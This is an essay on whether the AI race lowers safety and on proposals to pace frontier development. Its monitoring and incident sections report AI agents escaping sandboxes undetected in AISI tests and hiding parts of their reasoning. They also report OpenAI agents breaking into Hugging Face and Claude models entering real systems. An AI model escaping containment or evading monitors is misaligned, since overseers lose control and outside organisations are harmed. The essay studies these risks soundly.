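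Governments can also underestimate a rival. In September 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one a few weeks earlier. So the lesson of the missile gap is to find out what the other side is doing, and outsiders can see more of Chinese AI than they could of Soviet missiles. China's leading companies have let anyone download and test many of their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* says that in July 2026 Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to these models, which would make it easier for other countries to misjudge China's progress.

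The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that his evidence is out of date. Since he wrote, AGI has gained its own place in China's Five-Year Plan, and Chinese laboratories have begun to speak openly about self-improvement. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* includes earlier signs, from a podcaster who found "quiet confidence" on a trip in 2024 that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and who heard of national plans to build the chips and data centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh could answer that a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce the same signs, since American export controls were by then two years old. Both explanations fit the events, but they lead to different conclusions about what to do next. Calmer American conduct might still reduce China's effort if American conduct caused much of it, but it won't if China would have made the effort anyway.

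### Second place or haste

Even if China is racing, close behind and unwilling to stop, hurrying makes sense only if coming second would be bad enough. Suppose taking extra care would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by three percentage points, but would let China catch up a little. Whether haste is justified then depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be and how much the delay would raise its probability.

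| Added chance that China arrives first | Haste is better only if that outcome is at least |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | A tenth as bad as everyone's death |
| 10 percentage points | Three-tenths as bad |
| 1 percentage point | Three times as bad |

An official who expects a Chinese victory to mean permanent dictatorship over the whole world might accept the figures in the top two rows, but hardly anyone could accept those in the last. A long lead makes the added chance small, so it weakens the case for speed, although Trump cites America's lead as a reason to keep going. Anyone who doubts that care would reduce the danger at all will reach the opposite conclusion. Trump seems to doubt this, since he says the warnings are about "things that won't happen".

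In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. People who want America to race to superintelligence generally believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, China has a strong motive to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeds. A system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and haste makes that more likely. Whoever controlled it in Washington could also escape the checks that keep a democracy free, so America might win the race but lose the democracy it was trying to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which both do best by cooperating but each must trust the other to do so.

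One reply is that America's thousands of nuclear weapons might deter China from attacking. They are a good reason to doubt that China would bomb American data centres, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would hack them. A government that expected permanent defeat might also take risks it would normally avoid. Another reply is that superintelligence might give its owner a large but not decisive advantage. The danger of attack would then be smaller, but coming second would also be less harmful, and Bessent's claim that nothing else matters would no longer hold.

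The strongest objection is that a trust dilemma still ends in a race if neither side trusts the other. An American who accepts Katzke and Futerman's whole argument may still want to stay ahead until China agrees to verifiable limits. Bessent made a version of this point in May, when he said that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because America was ahead, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

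Staying ahead, however, is a different aim from going as fast as possible. Restricting chip exports and protecting models from theft both lengthen America's lead without bringing superintelligence closer, and a longer lead gives American companies more time to be careful. But Qing Yuan names export controls among the causes of falling trust between the great powers, so these controls could make it harder to persuade China to slow down, even though they make it safer for America to slow down alone.

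## Does racing make AI less safe?

A longer lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful, but that would make AI safer only if haste is part of the danger. A company that built AI with no rivals and no deadline might still lose control of it, because nobody has solved alignment. Anyone who blames racing for a failure has to show that the same developers would probably have avoided it under less pressure.

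### How haste could do harm

Companies in a hurry may test their models less, as OpenAI's testers said it had done. If rivalry is the cause, testing time should shrink when a rival is close and grow once the rival falls behind. Tests can also become less useful, however long they take. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the company's assessment of its own models, notes that Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research had "saturated", meaning that models now score too well for the tests to measure further improvement. A company without rivals would have the same problem, but it could delay training its next model until someone had written harder tests.

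Companies may also move staff and computing power from safety research to making models more capable. Suppose a company gives 10% of its computing power to safety, then expands its computing power fivefold and gives safety 5%. Its safety researchers now have two and a half times as much computing power, while everyone else has more than five times as much. Managers might have cut the share because a rival was catching up, or because the safety team had run out of useful experiments. Budgets and messages from the weeks after a rival's launch could show which reason applied, but companies rarely publish them.

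Rivalry gives companies a reason to hide what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden material, and outside experts who might have helped couldn't see it. The secrecy may also have done some good, since rivals could have used published techniques to speed up their own research. But competition would be a weak reason to hide information rivals couldn't use, such as how often a company's monitoring had failed.

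Fast progress also leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and companies release a new generation of models every six months, the law will arrive four generations after the models that prompted it, rather than two if they released one a year. Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the hope that pacing can add "just enough drag" for people to get the guardrails right in time. But governments can be slow for their own reasons. Trump called off an order on voluntary model reviews because he thought it could hold the industry back, and a slower industry might not have changed his mind. Anthropic's laboratory trials on biological weapons are better evidence against speed, because more powerful models arrived before the trials were finished.

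### Faster and worse work in structural biology

The best evidence that racing itself lowers quality comes from outside AI. Scholars have long worried that rewards for being first, such as patents and academic credit, lead to hurried work, but the effect had been hard to measure, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. *Race to the Bottom*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2025), measures it in structural biology.

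Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective scores for quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure would have looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work.

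Hill and Stein explain this with a model in which scientists weigh the benefit of improving their work against the risk that someone else will publish first. Suppose another month of work would make a result 3% more valuable, and a team that loses the race loses half the credit. If the team has a 5% chance of being beaten that month, waiting reduces its expected credit by 2.5%, so it keeps working. If more rivals join and the chance rises to 10%, the expected loss is 5%, and the team publishes what it has, even though its scientists are as conscientious as before. The most important projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them most.

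The difficulty of studying important proteins probably doesn't fully explain the worse results, because harder work should take longer and scientists finished these structures sooner. Hill and Stein also looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among them, the links between a structure's promise, the speed of the work and its quality were weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those links should have been just as strong. What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, takes this as a sign that competition need not lower quality if scientists have different incentives.

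Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971, or roughly $28 million to $163 million a year. This is a noticeable but not disastrous waste for one branch of biology.

The effect could be much larger in AI because the prize is larger. Structural biologists who lose a race still get most of what they wanted. An earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish. AI executives who expect the winner to control the most powerful technology in history have far more reason to hurry than those scientists do.

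Other differences could make the effect smaller. A biologist faces few consequences for depositing a mediocre structure, while an AI company whose model attacks someone may face lawsuits and lose customers. Quality in the archive also means the accuracy of a structure, which is only loosely related to whether people can control an AI system. The study shows that competition can make skilled people do worse work, but it can't be used to estimate how much less safe competition makes AI. Researchers would need to compare frontier companies that race with frontier companies that don't care about being first, and no companies like that exist.

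### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it hadn't noticed was very unlikely. It thought its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from any misalignment its tests had missed.

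In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

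The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company that wanted only praise would probably have used those powers.

Jurkovic and colleagues judged whether Anthropic's evidence was good enough, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic was too rushed to collect better evidence. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models are limited. If they are right, that protection will disappear as the models improve, and faster improvement leaves Anthropic less time to build a replacement.

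There may not be much time left. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The August report also disclosed a simpler failure. According to the security blogger's guide, Anthropic had for eleven months overlooked a gap in a classifier, or automated filter, for chemical and biological misuse. Busy staff are more likely to miss such gaps, but unhurried organisations miss them too. To connect the gap with racing, an investigator would need to find that someone had skipped a check to meet a launch date, or had asked for more staff to run the filters and seen them assigned to a product team instead.

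### Models that are harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before companies release them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

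One of these properties is the written chain of thought, which Pachocki had already said was becoming a less reliable check on models. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

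AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can do. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The newest model tested, whose developer AISI didn't name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts, so the rate hasn't risen with every model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

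These results would be worrying at any speed of development, and AISI tested the models without examining their developers' schedules. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, looked for technical causes. Models that had learned more from their initial training were better at reasoning without writing anything down, and some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make them better at controlling what they wrote. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, which suggests that the main cause is technical difficulty.

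Companies still choose their architectures and training methods. A company could accept a somewhat weaker model in return for reasoning that people can read, and this would be much easier if it had no rivals. If internal documents showed that managers had rejected engineers' proposal for a more readable design because a competitor would get ahead, racing would be part of the cause. The technical studies can't show whether that has happened.

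### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Amodei warns against treating this as one company's failure. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable but no better aligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His warning is about the risks of faster progress, and it doesn't establish whether OpenAI's containment was weak because the company was in a hurry.

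Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar accidents, in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, the tests, all built by the same outside partner, should have had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake gave them one. Haste makes ordinary engineering errors like this more likely, but they also happen without it.

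AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an incident during the institute's own testing. AISI doesn't sell models and has no rivals, so the incident suggests that capable agents are hard to contain even for an organisation outside the race. The comparison is imperfect because AISI tests models before their release and may have to work to the companies' timetables.

Anthropic does admit to one mistake that came partly from hurrying, though it was hurrying to tell the public about its incidents rather than to beat a competitor. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, and in its hurry it missed a further set in which Claude also had internet access. One transcript in that set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

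### The race to the top

Competition could also make AI safer. Amodei's strategy at Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that a company can take costly precautions and still succeed. Customers, employees and regulators can then ask why its rivals don't do the same. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said the strategy works best at the frontier. A company with an obsolete model can prove that its precautions are possible, but not that a company can take them and still win customers.

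Some of Anthropic's practices have spread and others haven't.

| Anthropic's practice | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework, September 2023 | OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
| Added stronger safeguards against biological weapons, May 2025 | OpenAI added similar ones in July 2025, but some competitors advertise looser restrictions |
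| Promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready | OpenAI gave itself room to relax its own requirements in 2025, and Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026 |
| Held back Mythos-class models for about four months, 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after finding signs of critical hacking abilities |
| Supported limits on exporting advanced chips | OpenAI stopped supporting them, according to Mowshowitz |

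Even the successes are hard to credit to Anthropic alone. The British government asked leading companies for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published frameworks anyway. OpenAI added its biological safeguards when its own models reached a level of ability that its framework treated as dangerous. Most of the practices that spread were also ones a company could adopt without falling behind in the race.

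A better defence of the strategy is that voluntary practices can become law, which rivals must then follow whether or not Anthropic's example persuaded them. Legislators can more easily require a practice that several companies already follow. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

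Bad practices can spread in the same way. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules for the models it uses internally. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility. Calvin also pointed to Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power and its report that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. But spending like this to stay at the frontier pressures rivals to spend more and go faster.

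Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. He no longer relies on example alone, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Some countries already base government supervisors inside banks, alongside the staff. Evaluators with this access could see how a company trains its models as well as test the finished ones, and would be well placed to notice if it cut a safety check when a competitor released something.

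### What extra time would buy

Like Pachocki, Amodei thinks safety research needs capable models, so he believes a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

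The findings on monitoring support his view of the timing. Researchers may lose much of their ability to read models' reasoning as models learn to solve harder problems without writing it out. Researchers could learn more from a year of studying models whose reasoning is still mostly readable than from a year in 2021, before such models existed, or a year after the reasoning stops being readable.

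But plenty of useful work doesn't depend on having strong models. Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, and governments started building an international inspection system in 2023 that takes seven years to finish. A two-year delay in either 2023 or 2027 would move the arrival date to the end of 2030, giving them time to finish. The same is true of protecting models from the best state hackers and of training enough inspectors. Amodei's point applies to research that needs the latest models, but for slow work on laws and institutions, time gained in 2023 would have been just as useful as time gained now.

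Waiting for better models to study could also go on indefinitely. In 2023, anyone could have said that the models of 2026 would be more informative, and they could now say the same of the models of 2028. Amodei answers that today's models already misbehave in ways worth studying and are getting close to the level at which misbehaviour could be catastrophic. That is a sensible point at which to slow down, provided that companies can tell how close they are. Jurkovic and colleagues question whether Anthropic would detect a higher risk, which is a reason to slow down earlier than its own measurements suggest.

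Lessons from today's models may also not apply to stronger ones. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, saying that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. This is a better argument for taking smaller steps than for building the stronger models at once on the grounds that only they will show the problems that matter. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can check whether a safety method still works before they depend on it, and a failure is more likely to happen while the damage is small.

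Extra time also helps only if companies use it for safety. Amodei writes that pacing must not become "an empty exercise", but a company could delay its next model while most of its researchers work on making the one after it more capable. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August, it kept its chips almost as busy as before. To know whether a slowdown had helped safety research, outsiders would need to see how much computing power and how many people the company had moved to safety.

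## Could the companies agree to slow down?

Outsiders can check how a company uses the time it gains by slowing down only if the company gives them access, and Dario Amodei's plan starts with that access. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, he proposed three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order.

| Step | What it needs | Progress by early December 2026 |
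|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside every frontier company | Access like an employee's, and independence from the company | Anthropic committed to this alone and has begun |
| Common safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies | Something to measure, a way to check it and legal permission to agree | Safety talks, and a public debate about what to measure |
| Agreement with authoritarian governments | Willing governments and a way to catch cheating | A US–China channel for reporting incidents, but no limits |

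Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the plan's direction on the same day. Musk did so without committing SpaceXAI to anything. According to Martin, Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. Hassabis was more cautious because the details still needed work. Those details include what to limit, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that cheats.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

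Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things evaluators could track: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations.

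METR's October study of Anthropic suggests how this might work. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects companies to capture their evaluators. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside will eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting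 firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

Amodei has asked governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, which partly answers this objection. In November he also proposed that government testers or licensed outsiders should be able to block both releases and internal training. The evaluators' pay would still be a problem, but legislators could solve it by making the companies pay into a common fund and letting a regulator hire the evaluators, so that no evaluator's salary depended on the company they were judging.

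At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. For now, a company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment but not a fine. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

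### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies and announced steps Anthropic had already taken. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists three steps Anthropic has taken. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment and security, and over 100 more were following. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

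Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He has a point, since by his account the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may also wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But Anthropic already had strong unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released four days later, describes three of them, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells. Anthropic's researchers could keep improving these models while they waited to pretrain the next one.

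The most unusual step is a limit on how Anthropic uses its own models. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it at once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them *s* times as fast, a wait of *N* days sets them back by *N*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

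| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore has little effect while people still do most of the work, and a larger one as AI takes over that work. This makes it well suited to slowing recursive self-improvement, but at its present length it barely slows anything else. It also depends on someone deciding which research counts as safety work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might also make it a better researcher.

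### What should a limit measure?

Companies that agree to slow down have to agree on what to limit. Computing power is the obvious candidate because outsiders can count chips and estimate how much of it a training run used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using computing power as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures.

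That first filter came to look much weaker in 2026. In December, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, 机器之心 reported. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above that number. A rule with that threshold today would not cover most of Anthropic's new models.

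Compute is a poor guide to capability because companies keep finding better ways to use it. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate of its share as perhaps 60% or 80%. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then two years after governments set a limit on compute, companies could stay within it and build a model that would have needed nine times as much when the limit was set.

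Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

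Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while models outgrew many tests. It also lets developers predict a model's strength before they finish training it. But it misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the scores Kaplan used to show this, and Lorica adds a further comparison.

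| OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly equal | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower, so better, for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents.

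Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model trained without the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a good agreement, but that other limits would work better.

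Measuring the finished model directly avoids some of these problems but creates others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that AI agents' measured abilities depend on how much computing power testers let them use. A model could stay below a limit when tested with little computing power and exceed it when a customer pays for more. An agreement would therefore have to set the amount of computing power for each test as well as the score. Kaplan wants to track loss, finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

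The companies could also agree to limit the computing power that goes into research. Kaplan doubts compute as a measure of a single model, but he still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to discover better methods, so a company with fewer chips for experiments would make fewer discoveries. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Under this proposal, safety work and service to customers would be exempt, and doubtful cases would count as capability research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage to the agreement than missing a dangerous one.

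That seems the most promising basis for an agreement, because it would slow pretraining, reinforcement learning and the search for new methods all at once. It would also be the hardest to check from outside, so it would need evaluators who can see what each chip is doing.

### Rivals may not be allowed to agree

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement to produce less is a classic example, because customers get less for their money. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University advised the antitrust agencies in 2026 to ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. By those criteria, companies could probably share a method for testing models, but an agreement to improve their products more slowly looks, on its face, like suppressing innovation.

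Good intentions may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could reply that they would be limiting a hazard to the whole world, but they can't count on a court to treat that differently. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial joint safety testing.

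Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and wanted the US government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They say the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter from AI company employees as a sign of earlier coordination.

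The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear behind pacing. He warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

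To win, the subscribers must show that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed them. Four executives can say similar things on the same day without having agreed to do anything, and the models their companies have released since September make harm hard to prove. But if the companies kept their word and slowed down together, the case would become stronger, because the subscribers would have the evidence they now lack.

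Opponents of an antitrust exemption worry that it could protect an ordinary cartel. If four companies postponed their next models together, each could go on charging high prices for its present one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and suggests ways to organise safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safe for companies to share test results or warn one another about incidents, but it would probably not be enough to protect a promise to build weaker models.

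Other plaintiffs want the courts to impose the kind of slowdown that the subscribers want forbidden. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that they are trying to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and that they quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. An order against all five companies would restrain them without any agreement between them, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors. The two cases also give executives a reason to say less in public, since lawyers in both have used their warnings against them.

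### Limits that governments set

If a law required companies to slow down, they wouldn't need to agree with one another or trust their rivals to do so voluntarily. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may help Amodei's proposals. The proposals would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

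The federal government already has some influence over releases. Under a June 2026 order, companies can voluntarily give it access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, because officials had also used export controls against Anthropic and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The Information reported in November that the administration has refused to publish details of the framework. Giving the government early access can delay the release of a dangerous product, but the company may train the model and use it internally in the meantime.

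On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the governments whose consent Amodei's third step requires. Its announced subjects do not include a limit on the speed of AI development, but common rules on disclosure would make a later limit easier to check.

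### Are the calls sincere?

The best evidence of sincerity is a commitment that binds the speaker, or lobbying for rules that would cost the speaker's company money.

Anthropic has gone beyond speeches by giving up at least six weeks and moving some of its most senior capability researchers to safety work. But it can reverse any of these steps, and investors seem to have liked them. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which would be worth around $120 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its first share sale. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Amodei could not have been sure that the shares would rise, since AI stocks had fallen after his September essay. Still, the delay would be stronger evidence of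 sincerity if it had lowered the company's value.

Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic went public in November. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Amodei's usual answer, that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to influence the industry, would justify almost any commercial decision.

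The charge of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. Stricter controls on chip exports to China would hurt Anthropic's competitors and do Anthropic little harm. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would most hurt whichever company had the best model and relied on it most heavily, which could easily be Anthropic. Amodei proposed that rule after Karpf wrote. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave Anthropic subject to stricter rules in California or New York.

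Goertzel goes further than Karpf and calls the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive" in the title of his essay, which implies that its failure was planned. If people deceive themselves as much as he thinks, Amodei could be sincere and still be mistaken about his motives. One answer is that a good rule doesn't depend on pure motives. If evaluators can block a training run, it matters much less whether the chief executive who invited them wanted safety, praise or an advantage over OpenAI.

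The companies' lobbying records are mixed. In June, Amodei admitted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws and export controls Anthropic and others had focused on were "not enough". The next test is whether Anthropic's lobbyists support a 2027 bill with a 60-day or 90-day wait, and keep supporting it if legislators remove the parts that would help the company. OpenAI has backed some state AI bills, and on 30 November it echoed the calls for guardrails, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But its president had earlier helped fund Leading the Future, which wants to override state laws.

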